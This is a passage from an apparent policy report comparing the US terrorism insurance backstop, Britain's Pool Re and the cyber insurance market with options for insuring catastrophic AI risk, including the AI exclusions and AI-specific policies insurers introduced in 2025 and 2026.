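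The Treasury charges no premium in advance. After an attack, it recovers money through recoupment, a surcharge that insurers collect from their customers. Each year the Treasury calculates a threshold, $58.7bn for 2026, from insurers' deductibles. If the industry's own payments fall below that threshold, the Treasury must collect 140% of the federal money that filled the gap. It may also recover any federal payments beyond that, at its discretion. The surcharge applies to every eligible policy, even if the customer declined terrorism cover.

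### Who would pay for an attack

An insurer with $1bn of eligible premium and a $700m loss from a certified attack would pay the first $200m as its deductible and 20% of the remaining $500m, for a total of $300m. The Treasury would pay the other $400m. If there were no other losses that year, the Treasury would then have to collect $560m in surcharges. Insurers earned $327bn of eligible premium in 2025, so a business that paid $100,000 for its insurance would owe about $171.

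With larger attacks, the split depends on how widely the loss is spread. Suppose attacks in 2026 caused $100bn of insured losses. The losses could fall on all insurers in proportion to their premiums, or entirely on a group of insurers with combined premiums of $100bn.

| | Spread across all insurers | Concentrated on some |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers' deductibles | $65.4bn | $20bn |
| Insurers' 20% share above them | $6.9bn | $16bn |
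| Treasury | $27.7bn | $64bn |
| Compulsory surcharges afterwards | $0 | $31.8bn |

The program protects an insurer against a loss that is large for its size, such as the destruction of a district where it has many customers. It gives the industry as a whole much less protection. If losses of $60bn fell on every insurer in proportion to premium, each would lose about 18% of its premium, which is less than its deductible, so the Treasury would pay nothing. A faulty AI model used across the economy might likewise lead to moderate claims on many insurers at once. A backstop for such failures would need a deductible for the whole industry as well as one for each insurer.

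### Britain charges in advance

Britain had gone through a similar withdrawal a decade earlier. After an IRA bomb wrecked the Baltic Exchange in the City of London in April 1992, reinsurers announced that they would stop covering terrorism, and insurers said they would follow. In 1993 the government and the industry set up Pool Re, a mutual reinsurer owned by the insurers that use it. Members pay it premiums to reinsure the terrorism cover they sell. After an attack, each member pays losses up to its retention, and Pool Re pays the rest from its accumulated fund. If the fund ran out, the British Treasury would lend Pool Re an unlimited amount to cover the remaining losses, and Pool Re would repay the loan from later premiums. Pool Re pays the Treasury for this guarantee.

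Pool Re has built up a fund of several billion pounds and has paid its claims without drawing on the guarantee. The American program has no comparable fund. American insurers, excluding captives, earned about $64.1bn in terrorism premiums between 2003 and 2025, but none of that money paid for the federal layer.

The lack of a premium matters even though surcharges may recover the money. If the insurer in the example had a 1% chance each year of the $700m loss, the federal promise would be worth $4m a year in expected payments. A public reinsurer could charge an insurer with all its customers in Lower Manhattan more for that promise than one with customers scattered across Nebraska. The American program gives it to both for free, and after an attack customers in Nebraska pay the same rate of surcharge as those in Manhattan.

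Advance payment also lets a public reinsurer reward precautions. Pool Re long charged more for property in central London than in the countryside, and has offered small discounts to businesses that adopt approved security measures. It has also paid for research on how attacks cause damage. The American program offers no security discounts and sets no security standards, though the Treasury has partnered with the National Science Foundation on research to improve models of terrorism and catastrophic cyber risk.

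A premium improves safety only if it depends on something the payer can change. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) gives the example of the fees nuclear operators once paid for federal indemnity. The government multiplied each plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate, so an operator could lower its fee only by designing a smaller plant. Pool Re's rates by location had much the same weakness, because a business can't easily move its headquarters out of London. An AI program that charged developers only by revenue or computing power used would have the same problem.

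### Take-up, private capacity and moral hazard

Most American businesses now have some terrorism cover. Among the package policies that smaller companies tend to buy, those that included it accounted for about 78% of premiums in recent years. About 31% of insurers charge nothing extra for it, and where insurers do charge, the terrorism portion averages about 2.6% of the premium. Take-up has declined somewhat, and more so when measured by the amount of cover, but the Federal Insurance Office could not tell whether terrorism or the wider insurance market was responsible.

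Private insurers have also taken on more of the risk. The program had no trigger at first. Congress set one at $50m for 2006, doubled it for 2007, and raised it in steps to $200m by 2020. Because deductibles are a percentage of premiums, they rise as the industry grows. The industry figure used for recoupment, a three-year average of total deductibles, rose from $48.5bn in 2024 to $58.7bn in 2026. The Federal Insurance Office saw no disruption from these changes and found that private terrorism reinsurance has grown since 2002, though more slowly than reinsurance for natural catastrophes.

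It is harder to say how much of this the program caused. Aon, a large insurance broker, told the Treasury that property terrorism prices had fallen by about 80% since the program began and that take-up had risen by roughly 130%. But the program began when the market was in shock, and the United States has not had another attack on the scale of 2001, so prices would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. Most of those who praised the program to the Treasury were insurers, brokers and property owners, who benefit from it. Private reinsurers can hardly compete for a layer that the government provides free, so their modest growth does not show how much they would sell without the program.

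There is even less evidence on moral hazard, because the program has never paid a claim. Its terms still leave an insurer with substantial losses. In the example, the insurer bears the first $200m in full, which gives it a good reason not to insure too many buildings in one district. Beyond that point, another $100m of exposure would cost it only $20m in an attack, so it has less reason to limit its exposure once losses become catastrophic.

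The price of terrorism insurance gives property owners little incentive to improve security. If a policy costs $100,000 and carries an average terrorism charge, $2,600 of that is for terrorism. A 10% discount on that portion for barriers and guards would save the owner $260 a year, far less than the guards would cost. Larger discounts might not be justified either, because barriers at one building may send an attacker to the building next door. The first building's insurer would then save money, but total losses would stay the same.

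Trout defends public programs because he thinks the realistic alternative is an unpriced bailout. A government can't credibly promise to leave victims without help after a major disaster, so it already bears part of the risk. In his later article on frontier AI, Trout calls the carelessness that comes from expecting such a rescue "charity hazard." A program could reduce it by collecting premiums beforehand and leaving private companies with part of each loss. The American terrorism program leaves companies with part of the loss but doesn't collect premiums beforehand, although businesses can at least expect to share the bill through surcharges.

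### Renewal and the gap after a disaster

The program was meant to last three years, but Congress has extended it four times, most recently to the end of 2027. Trout recommends that AI programs also have an expiry date, or rules that gradually shift the risk to private companies, so that a program does not last longer than needed. But expiry dates have a disadvantage for policyholders, because a one-year policy sold in July 2027 will run six months past the program's current end.

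Insurers write exclusions into their policies that take effect if the program expires. According to Senator Crapo's office in *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, these exclusions removed terrorism cover immediately and without notice when the program briefly lapsed in December 2014. The senator was arguing for renewal, but property owners also told the Treasury that they had received policies with such exclusions when Congress left renewal until the program's final year.

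Congress has started earlier this time. In June 2026, the House voted 373 to 15 to extend the program through 2034 (Roundtable Weekly, *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization*, 2026). Its bill would also raise the minimum loss for certification from $5m to $10m in 2029. The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 on 28 September without opposition. The two bills differ, so the chambers still have to agree on one text (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026).

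Another provision of the House bill would require the Treasury to publish a notice within 30 days of starting to consider whether an attack was terrorism, according to IA Magazine's *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization*. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, businesses there waited without knowing whether the Treasury would certify the attack, and it never did. Certification can affect policyholders as well as insurers, because some policies treat certified and uncertified attacks differently.

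Britain and the United States both designed their backstops after reinsurers had announced their withdrawal. Britain had several months' warning before treaties expired, but American businesses went more than a year without a program. A large AI loss could leave a similar gap, because a reinsurer can add an exclusion at the next renewal, while a legislature needs much longer to agree on who should pay. Congress could write the rules for certification, deductibles and premiums beforehand and leave the program inactive until private cover disappeared. It would have to set premiums without a large loss to guide it, which is a good reason to make them easy to revise.

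### Attacks, accidents and misuse

Terrorism and catastrophic AI risk trouble insurers for some of the same reasons. Large losses are rare, one cause can produce many claims, and the best information is often secret. Intelligence agencies know things about terrorist plots that insurers don't, just as AI developers do about their unreleased models. Deliberate misuse of AI is the most similar to terrorism, because criminals, like terrorists, adapt to defences. If one developer strengthens its safeguards, some criminals will move to a competitor's model, and an insurer that covers only the first developer will overestimate how much harm the safeguards prevented.

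A business that buys terrorism insurance is a potential victim with little control over whether anyone attacks it, whereas an AI developer buys liability insurance against harm it could cause itself. The developer can reduce the risk of accidents through its testing, safeguards and release decisions, so free public reinsurance would weaken safety incentives more in AI than it does in terrorism. Proposals to copy the federal terrorism program for AI have to deal with this difference.

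The existing program would cover few AI losses. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers by mistake, nobody would have intended to coerce the public, so the Treasury could not certify the event. A ransom attack using the same agent would usually not qualify either. Even a political attack might be only partly covered. Cyber policies qualify if insurers write them in an eligible line, but professional liability insurance, which technology companies often buy against claims that their products failed, does not. If terrorists used AI to help make a biological weapon, many property policies could exclude the damage, while workers' compensation would still have to pay.

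Hermann points out in *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* that Congress designed the program for physical terrorism, and questions whether it could work for a catastrophic cyberattack. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) wants a separate federal program for cyber risk. Certification depends on who carried out an attack and why, and investigators may need months to trace one that came through other people's computers. If an autonomous AI agent carried out the attack, they might also have to establish whether any person intended it.

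## Cyber insurance: correlated losses and the limits of insurers' influence

A cyber policy covers a business's costs after an attack or a computer failure, such as data recovery, lost income and customer lawsuits. Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI because thousands of policyholders can depend on the same product. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks, by sending out a faulty update.

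Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, point out that selling policies in different regions and industries does little to spread cyber risk, because companies everywhere rely on the same few operating systems and cloud providers. Companies do not yet depend as much on AI models. The reinsurance broker Howden Re reports in *Cyber's next phase starts here* (2026) that among companies with revenue above $5bn, more than 60% use Amazon's main cloud computing service, while roughly a quarter use the leading providers of language models.

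### How old policies came to pay for cyber losses

Many of the early losses fell on insurers that had not charged for them. A property policy often covers every cause of loss except those it excludes, and insurers wrote many such policies with fires and burst pipes in mind. If the wording did not mention malicious software, a customer could claim for computers ruined by an attack. The industry called this unstated coverage "silent cyber".

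In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from a hijacked update to Ukrainian accounting software into companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4bn under its property policies, but its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action. New Jersey courts ruled for Merck in 2021 and, on appeal, in 2023, holding that the exclusion did not apply to this kind of attack on a civilian company. The trial judge noted that the insurers had never updated the wording to mention cyberattacks. The insurers still in the case settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could rule.

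Lloyd's of London, a market of many separate insurers and reinsurers, acted before those rulings. In 2019 it told them to state in their policies whether they covered cyber losses, as Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* recounts. They could exclude the losses or cover them explicitly and charge for them. The rule took effect for property damage policies in January 2020 and reached liability policies and reinsurance treaties in stages. The wider industry needed several years to rewrite its policies, and most cyber cover moved into policies of its own. Insurers now have a similar problem with AI, which may be harder to separate from the other risks in a policy.

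In August 2022 Lloyd's told its insurers to exclude war from stand-alone cyber policies, as well as state-backed cyberattacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. The requirement applied to policies that began or renewed from 31 March 2023. Many cyber policies also exclude failures of critical infrastructure, such as the power grid. These exclusions remove cover for some of the events most likely to hit every policyholder at once.

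Courts have hardly tested the newer exclusions. Merck's case concerned an older property policy, and there is still no settled case law on what counts as "cyber war" for insurance, according to FDD's *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), the think tank's comment to the US Treasury. Insurers have paid for some attacks that governments attributed to foreign states. FDD wants them to keep covering such attacks unless there are major combat operations between states, and to exclude infrastructure failures only when an essential service goes down across a large area.

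### How insurers and reinsurers share the losses

Howden Re's *Into the Cyberverse* (2025) puts worldwide cyber premium at $15.85bn for 2025, of which insurers cede about 36% to reinsurers. They cede 32% of premium through quota share and only 4% through excess-of-loss and similar contracts. Some insurers buy no quota share, so those that do cede more than 32% through it on average. The quota shares in Howden Re's placement data on 1 July 2026 averaged 47.1%, only 1.5 points lower than a year earlier.

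Quota share suits a risk with little history because the reinsurer also earns money from the insurer's ordinary business and relies less on estimating how often rare disasters happen. But after insurers raised their prices in 2021 and 2022, they wanted to keep more of the profit. Howden Re estimates that the average quota share cession fell from 57% to 45% in the five years to 2025, while insurers bought more cover specifically for large losses.

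In a catastrophe, a quota share can protect an insurer less than its percentage suggests, because reinsurers often cap what they pay at a multiple of the premium they receive. Suppose an insurer collects $100m in premiums and cedes 45%, with a cap of 300%. In a year with $50m of claims, the reinsurer pays $22.5m. If a cloud failure causes $500m of claims, the reinsurer pays $135m, three times its $45m premium, instead of the $225m that a 45% share would otherwise require. The insurer must pay the other $365m itself or recover part of it under other contracts. Howden Re's market totals imply an average cap of about 3.8 times premium. In its model, insurers and reinsurers bear roughly equal burdens up to a 1-in-200 year. In worse years, insurers' results deteriorate faster as the reinsurance runs out.

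Competition probably limits reinsurers' influence over this market, even though five of them hold 62% of it. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* argues that reinsurers "hold the keys to market discipline" because they set underwriting standards and shape prices. But 62 reinsurers were competing for the business in 2025, so if one insisted on strict security conditions, an insurer could probably find another that didn't. Reinsurers have also been cutting their prices after several years without a major catastrophe. Contracts that cover an insurer's total losses for the year had an average rate on line of 7.23% in July 2026, and Howden Re puts the average price cut at close to 20% after adjusting for exposure.

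Since 2023 insurers and reinsurers have also raised money through cyber catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose principal if a defined cyber disaster occurs. The bonds add capacity without increasing the exposure of the same few reinsurers, but in 2025 they provided only about $735m of cover, or 2% of what all cyber reinsurance could pay. S&P Global Ratings counted only one new deal in the first half of 2026, a $35m bond from the reinsurer Hannover Re that covers major cloud outages. Beazley and Chubb renewed bonds in 2025 or 2026, while AXIS and Swiss Re let their publicly placed ones lapse.

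S&P attributes the slowdown mainly to cheap ordinary reinsurance, which leaves insurers with little reason to pay bond investors. Investors also worry that a sponsor may hold on to their money long after an incident, because cyber claims can take a long time to settle. They therefore prefer to cover single, extreme events and leave everyday losses to reinsurers.

### What the loss record shows

The main cyber events so far have cost insurers modest amounts compared with the premiums they collect. The insured losses in the table come from Trout's article on regulation by insurance, and the shares of premium come from Howden Re.

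| Event | Insured loss | Share of that year's cyber premium |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry attack, 2017 | $60m | 1.5% |
| NotPetya attack, 2017 | $3bn | 7.0% |
| CrowdStrike failure, 2024 | $400m to $1.5bn | 4.0% |

Trout concludes that insurers have priced catastrophic cyber risk fairly well. Despite the two attacks in 2017, the industry paid out only 32.4% of its premiums in claims that year (its loss ratio), less than in the years before. Even among insurers that write the largest and most complex policies, few had loss ratios above 100% between 2015 and 2017, and the worst-hit usually recovered within a year or two. Early reports suggest that the CrowdStrike failure did not raise premiums much.

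NotPetya is weak evidence for this conclusion. If its $3bn of insured losses had been 7% of cyber premium, total premium in 2017 would have been about $43bn. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* puts it at only $16.4bn for 2026. The WannaCry figures imply premium of about $4bn in 2017, and 7% of that is $280m. If the two sources count losses the same way, more than nine-tenths of NotPetya's insured losses fell on other policies, such as Merck's property cover. Property insurers paid for a risk they had not priced, which is partly why cyber insurers had a good year.

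Many separate attacks caused the industry's worst years. In 2020 and 2021, loss ratios rose sharply as criminals used ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Trout treats this as a failure to foresee the pandemic, when fear and a hurried shift to remote work made companies easier to attack. But the Federal Insurance Office dates the surge in ransomware from 2019, so the pandemic can explain only part of it.

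Insurers recovered by raising prices, demanding better security and narrowing their cover. Many customers' premiums doubled or tripled (Schwarcz and Wolff, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, 2025). Total US cyber premiums rose from $4.1bn in 2020 to $9.7bn in 2022 (NAIC, *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market*, 2025). Repricing worked because ransomware losses arrived gradually and most policies last only a year. It would help much less after a single catastrophe, because insurers would owe all the claims before they could raise prices.

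Prices have since fallen, and claims are growing again. The US loss ratio reached 53% in 2025, the first time it had passed 50% since the ransomware spike, according to AM Best figures in Claims Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026).

Restrictive policy terms also help to explain the low losses, as Trout acknowledges. Besides the war and infrastructure exclusions, many policies pay for lost income only after an outage has lasted several hours, which reduced claims from the CrowdStrike outage. Insurers also limit how much cover they sell. The Federal Insurance Office counted $1.9tn of cyber limits in the United States, compared with $159tn of commercial property limits. Many policies also set a lower limit for extortion, and an even lower one for the ransom.

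As a result, victims bear most of the cost themselves. US insurers' cyber claims came to about $3bn in 2023, while the White House had estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the economy between $57bn and $109bn in 2016. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is so wide that cyber insurers' profits are little evidence of whether they could price the losses they don't cover.

The record also includes no losses close to the size that reinsurers worry about most. In Howden Re's model, a year with both NotPetya and CrowdStrike would be only a 1-in-8 year. Trout cites a 2023 estimate that a 1-in-250-year loss for US insurers would be $30bn, roughly three years of premium. Insurers may have priced such an event correctly, but we can't tell from the losses since 2017.

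### Whether insurers made their customers more secure

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to work out how to expand the cyber insurance market. They hoped insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked, offer discounts for them, and update their requirements every year, much faster than a regulator could. Schwarcz and Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity policy, argue that cyber insurers largely failed to do this and that AI insurers probably will too, for the same reasons.

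One reason was that insurers had too little data. The law required American companies to report thefts of personal information but few other incidents, so many kept other attacks secret to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Attackers also changed their methods in response to new defences, which made old claims a poor guide to future ones. The surge in ransomware caught insurers by surprise even though they had been collecting claims data for well over a decade.

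Insurers also found it hard to tell careful customers from careless ones. They rely mainly on long questionnaires, and a company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication (a login that requires a second proof of identity besides a password) while leaving it off for some older accounts. A technical inspection would catch this, but it costs money, and customers who dislike the intrusion can go to a competitor. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, so a hospital that spends an extra $1m on security pays the same premium as another hospital of the same size with the same policy.

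Legal defence made the data problem worse. Early cyber policies were largely a response to lawsuits over stolen data. According to a 2015 Ponemon Institute survey, the average company that suffered a breach spent $1.07m on lawyers, more than on detecting and investigating it. After an incident, the insurer often supplies the lawyers who oversee the investigation. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that these lawyers sometimes avoid recording which safeguards were in place, because the company's opponents could use that record in court. The insurer then lacks the information it needs to learn which safeguards work. In their view, insurers ended up reducing their customers' liability more than their risk.

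They expect AI to be even harder, because few companies have to report AI incidents, experts disagree about which safeguards work, and insurers employ few people who could examine a model. They therefore want regulators to require incident reports, audits and tests now. In cybersecurity, Congress did not pass a broad reporting law for critical infrastructure until 2022, twenty years after California's first law on data breaches.

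FDD largely agrees, although it favours expanding cyber insurance. It adds that insurers have seldom used the claims process to hold customers to the security measures they said they had, perhaps because they feared losing business or court cases.

The main evidence that insurers do influence security comes from their conditions of cover. Insurers can refuse to sell a policy to a company that lacks a basic safeguard, even if they can't calculate how much the safeguard is worth. Many now require multi-factor authentication, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers with making it standard practice. FDD acknowledges that security chiefs also say an insurer's questions help them persuade their boards to spend more. S&P attributes the industry's recent profits partly to insurers' security requirements.

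Insurers probably sped up the adoption of such measures, since they tightened their requirements just when companies badly wanted ransomware cover. It is harder to say by how much, because ransomware itself gave companies a strong reason to improve their logins, and software providers and regulators were pressing for the same change. Adopting a safeguard on paper also doesn't prove that losses fell. Schwarcz and Wolff's case has a similar gap, because they don't compare attacks on similar companies with and without insurance in either of their articles. The cyber market does show that insurers can enforce a measure simple enough to describe in a sentence. They have had much less success in rewarding good security overall, and the safety of an AI model depends on many choices that a questionnaire would miss.

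Trout concedes that insurers will struggle to price each AI developer's technology, but argues that crude prices can still do some good. Suppose an insurer charges every AI company $1,000 a year for each hospital that uses its model. Making the model safer doesn't lower a company's premium, but expanding from 100 hospitals to 1,000 raises it from $100,000 to $1m. The company may then decide against some of the less valuable deployments. Trout counts this restraint as a benefit because he thinks competition is pushing developers to release products too quickly and too widely.

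The argument holds only if premiums reflect the harm. If the policy excludes catastrophes or has a low limit, the premium leaves out most of the danger, and the developer will still expand too far. Charging the same price for safe and dangerous products could also drive out a careful company with thin margins before a careless one with rich investors.

Cyber insurance differs from AI developers' liability insurance in two ways. First, as with terrorism insurance, the company that buys the policy is often the victim, so it already has a strong reason to protect itself. A developer's failures mostly harm others, which leaves more for insurance to correct. Second, an insurer can't afford a month of expert testing for a policy that costs a small business a few thousand dollars, but it could for a frontier developer that pays tens of millions. That would ease the problem of expense that Schwarcz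 and Wolff describe, but not the disagreement over which safeguards work.

### The proposed federal backstop

Insurers have asked the federal government several times to reinsure catastrophic cyber losses. In June 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, recommended that officials assess whether such help was warranted. ExecutiveGov's *Treasury Department Solicits Comments on Potential Federal Cyber Insurance* reported that the Treasury then asked the public which incidents should count as catastrophic and how a program might work. In November 2023 a Treasury official announced a "tentative conclusion" that any backstop would cover only catastrophic risk and leave the rest to the private market, according to Claims Journal's *Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Warranted With Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2023).

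FDD has since proposed a more detailed program. It would start to pay once cyber losses across the industry passed a set amount, so nobody would have to certify who carried out an attack or why. As in the terrorism program, each insurer would bear a deductible and a share of the losses above it, and federal payments would be capped. The Treasury would set the insurers' shares by regulation, which is easier to revise than a statute. The program would cover only risks that insurers already accept, so it would exclude war.

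An industry-wide trigger suits a software failure that causes moderate losses at hundreds of insurers, a case the terrorism program handles badly. But FDD would also copy that program's funding, at least in the early years, by recovering the money through surcharges after a disaster, because it argues that nobody yet has the data to set a fair premium in advance. As with terrorism, insurers with concentrated risks would then pay nothing extra for the protection. In return, however, insurers that joined would have to share anonymised data on incidents and on the victims' defences. This would address the shortage of data that Schwarcz and Wolff describe, but only if lawyers had allowed someone to record the data.

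The need for a program is in dispute. FDD argues that private reinsurers can't solve the problem because they face the same shared dependencies as insurers, and that AI tools for finding software flaws are making it worse. Howden Re also sees AI increasing the number of flaws discovered, but says the number that attackers exploit has not risen to match. State insurance regulators told the Treasury that there was no shortage of cyber insurance comparable to the insurance shortage after 9/11, and a large insurers' trade association said that private products were still evolving to deal with systemic losses. Commercial property owners and a mutual that insures utilities favoured separate federal legislation.

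The Federal Insurance Office reported this disagreement in June 2026 and said it would continue to monitor the market. Cheap reinsurance supports the opponents' case for now, but it follows several years of low losses and could disappear after one year of high losses. The cyber reinsurance that Howden Re counted worldwide could pay at most $31.2bn in total. That is about the same as the estimated 1-in-250-year loss in the United States alone, and one event would not trigger every contract.

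## AI exclusions and AI policies in 2025 and 2026

Most commercial insurance policies still do not define AI, according to Howden Re's *AI liability in casualty*. Insurers may therefore have to pay for AI accidents they never priced, just as property insurers had to pay for unpriced losses from the NotPetya cyberattack. During 2026, American insurers gained the right to exclude AI losses from many commercial policies, while a few specialist insurers expanded policies that explicitly cover AI losses for a premium. By December it was still unclear who would pay for a serious accident.

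### What the new exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard wording that most US commercial insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for general liability insurance, which covers businesses against ordinary claims from outsiders. Carrier Management (2026) published Verisk's summary of them.

| Form | Losses it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
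|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in cover for products sold and work completed |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation and some copyright claims. Suppose a shop's chatbot gives one customer bad instructions for installing a washing machine, which floods the kitchen, and tells another that a rival shop is a fraud. The insurer could refuse both the first customer's claim and the rival's if the shop's policy includes CG 40 47, but only the rival's claim if it includes CG 40 48 instead.

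The phrase "arising out of" makes the exclusions broad. National Law Review points out that AI need not be the only cause of an injury, so the insurer and the policyholder would argue over whether AI was connected closely enough to the injury for the exclusion to apply.

It is less clear whether the forms exclude harm done by AI agents. A senior London underwriter told Insurance Insider that the forms deal with chatbots but do not effectively address agents. ISO defines generative AI as a model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. An agent built on a language model seems to meet this definition, but the insurer would have to link the harm to something the model generated. If an agent emptied a bank account, a court might attribute the loss to the commands it wrote or to the person who gave it access. Some insurers have written their own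 definitions that name autonomous agents, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, an article from the Big “I”, the trade association of independent insurance agents.

AIG, WR Berkley and Great American each asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from corporate liability policies, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. AIG told the Illinois regulator that such claims would probably increase over time, but that it had "no plans to implement" the exclusion. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including claims over products that merely contain it.

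Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to policies that protect directors, professionals and the managers of employee benefit plans. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) quotes its definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Read literally, this definition includes spam filters. Jones Day, which advises policyholders, argues that courts should interpret exclusions narrowly and require insurers to draft them clearly. Courts have not yet ruled on the AI exclusions, so nobody knows how broadly they would read this one.

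### How widely insurers use them

The best public data on AI exclusions are counts of filings, but filing an exclusion with a regulator allows an insurer to use it without requiring it to. Insuraviews, which tracks filings, analysed more than 40,000 policy forms of all kinds that US insurers filed between 1 January and 21 April 2026. Seven insurers accounted for over 60% of the generative AI exclusions, according to Big "I". Regulators had approved about 41% and rejected less than 1%, so most of the rest were presumably pending.

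About 40% of the AI exclusions that insurers filed were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a company's primary policy runs out. A company with a $10m primary policy and $90m of excess cover could therefore keep AI cover in its primary policy but lose it in the excess. It would still be insured for a chatbot's small mistakes, but its cover for a large one would fall from $100m to $10m. Insurers usually rely on reinsurance for such high limits, so reinsurers' concerns may have influenced these filings, but the filings do not show this.

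Evidence on use of the exclusions is mixed. In June, people in the market told Insurance Insider that they seldom saw insurers or reinsurers using them in the United States, partly because falling prices made it harder to reduce coverage. The Lloyd's Market Association, which drafts standard clauses for insurers at Lloyd's, had not yet received a request for one on AI. In July, the Verisk executive who helped write the ISO forms did not know how many insurers had adopted them. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a think tank's report that found most insurers silent on AI.

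Other accounts describe faster change. According to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, the broker Willis found that during 2025 professional liability insurers moved from not mentioning AI in their policies to either covering it explicitly or adding absolute exclusions. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies by November 2026.

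Filing counts could also miss part of the change. According to Howden Re, most of it is among excess and surplus lines insurers, which take risks that ordinary insurers refuse and generally do not have to file their forms. The law firm Fenwick says insurers have also narrowed AI cover by revising definitions and application questions, without adding a conspicuous exclusion. The use of exclusions is probably still uneven, but more common in some specialist markets than filings alone would suggest.

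Insurers are acting before they have paid many claims. A study by the broker Gallagher, using data from Testudo, which sells AI insurance, found that AI lawsuits increased by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The chief executive of Marsh, another large broker, nonetheless described "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Both can be true, because the lawsuits started from a low number and many are unresolved. The sums sought can be large. A Minnesota solar company is seeking more than $110m from Google over an AI-generated search summary that included a made-up state lawsuit against the company.

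### Policies that name AI losses

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) catalogues 14 products and endorsements that expressly cover AI losses. It relies on public material, mostly from the insurers, and warns that the contracts may cover less than the marketing implies. The table gives the five best-known products. A dash means the catalogue lists no figure or condition.

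| Product | What triggers payment | Limit | Who carries the risk | Required standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | A model performs worse than its seller guaranteed | – | Munich Re, with the insurer Mosaic | – |
| Armilla | Hallucinations and other model errors | $25m | Chaucer, Axis Capital, Swiss Re, Greenlight Re | – |
| AXA XL's endorsement | Generative AI losses added to a cyber policy | – | AXA XL | – |
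| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Failures of AI agents | $50m | – | Audit against AIUC-1 |
| Testudo | Harm caused by a company's generative AI | – | Insurers at Lloyd's | – |

Munich Re has sold aiSure, which covers guarantees of AI performance, since 2018. Suppose a software company guarantees that its fraud detector will catch 95% of fraudulent payments, and the rate drops to 90% as criminals change their methods. The company owes its customers compensation under the guarantee, and Munich Re reimburses it. A claim requires proof that the detector missed its target, but not proof of negligence. Munich Re needs to know how often the model fails to set a price, so the product effectively requires performance data even though the catalogue lists no formal standard. This kind of contract covers software that underperforms, but it would do little for third parties harmed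 by the software.

Armilla, AIUC and Testudo sell policies but mostly leave the risk with other companies. Armilla is a managing general agent, which selects customers and writes policies on behalf of insurers. It began selling AI liability cover in April 2025 and raised its limit to $25m in January 2026. *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* (Araullo, 2026) names Armilla's four backers but not their shares. Testudo began underwriting in January 2026 after taking part in an accelerator programme at Lloyd's (S&P Global). AXA XL has offered its endorsement since October 2024. According to its announcement, the endorsement covers poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of AI regulation, and is meant for companies building their own generative models.

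AIUC's product comes closest to the supervision that AI governance researchers hope for, because it ties cover to an audit. Leung and colleagues found that its public material covers 44 of the 55 AI threats they examined, more than any other product. However, AIUC both developed the audit standard and sells the insurance, and has done so only since 2025. It will need several years of claims to show that agents that pass the audit cause fewer losses than agents that fail.

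QBE has used regulation for the same purpose. Its endorsement covers fines under the EU AI Act only if the policyholder can show that it complied with the Act's governance requirements.

These limits are small compared with what insurers could absorb. Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m from a single company. He was more worried about one model's failure causing thousands of claims. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers such losses across many insurers. Insurers probably set low limits more because they fear that a single failure could affect many policyholders, and have little claims data, than because they couldn't pay one large claim.

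### What reinsurers have done

Reinsurance treaties are private contracts, and no AI clause from one appears to be public. The best-documented step by reinsurers has been to take on AI risk. Swiss Re and Greenlight Re back Armilla's products, and Munich Re sells its own. In March 2026, Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched AI liability insurance for small businesses, covering injuries, property damage and advertising claims. So some reinsurers will accept AI losses when they can choose the risk and limit its size.

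Munich Re's Michael von Gablenz has said that even the best AI model will sometimes make mistakes, which is a reason to insure errors as an ordinary, measurable cost. According to Digital Insurance, Swiss Re reported that one in four cyber breaches in the first half of 2026 involved AI. Large US companies had an average of $120m in cyber cover, and about ten losses a year exceeded that amount. Swiss Re saw the most room for growth among small and medium-sized companies, most of which have no cyber policy. HSB's head of cyber told Snape (2026) that insurers should keep AI-powered attacks within cyber policies because "you can't really separate them".

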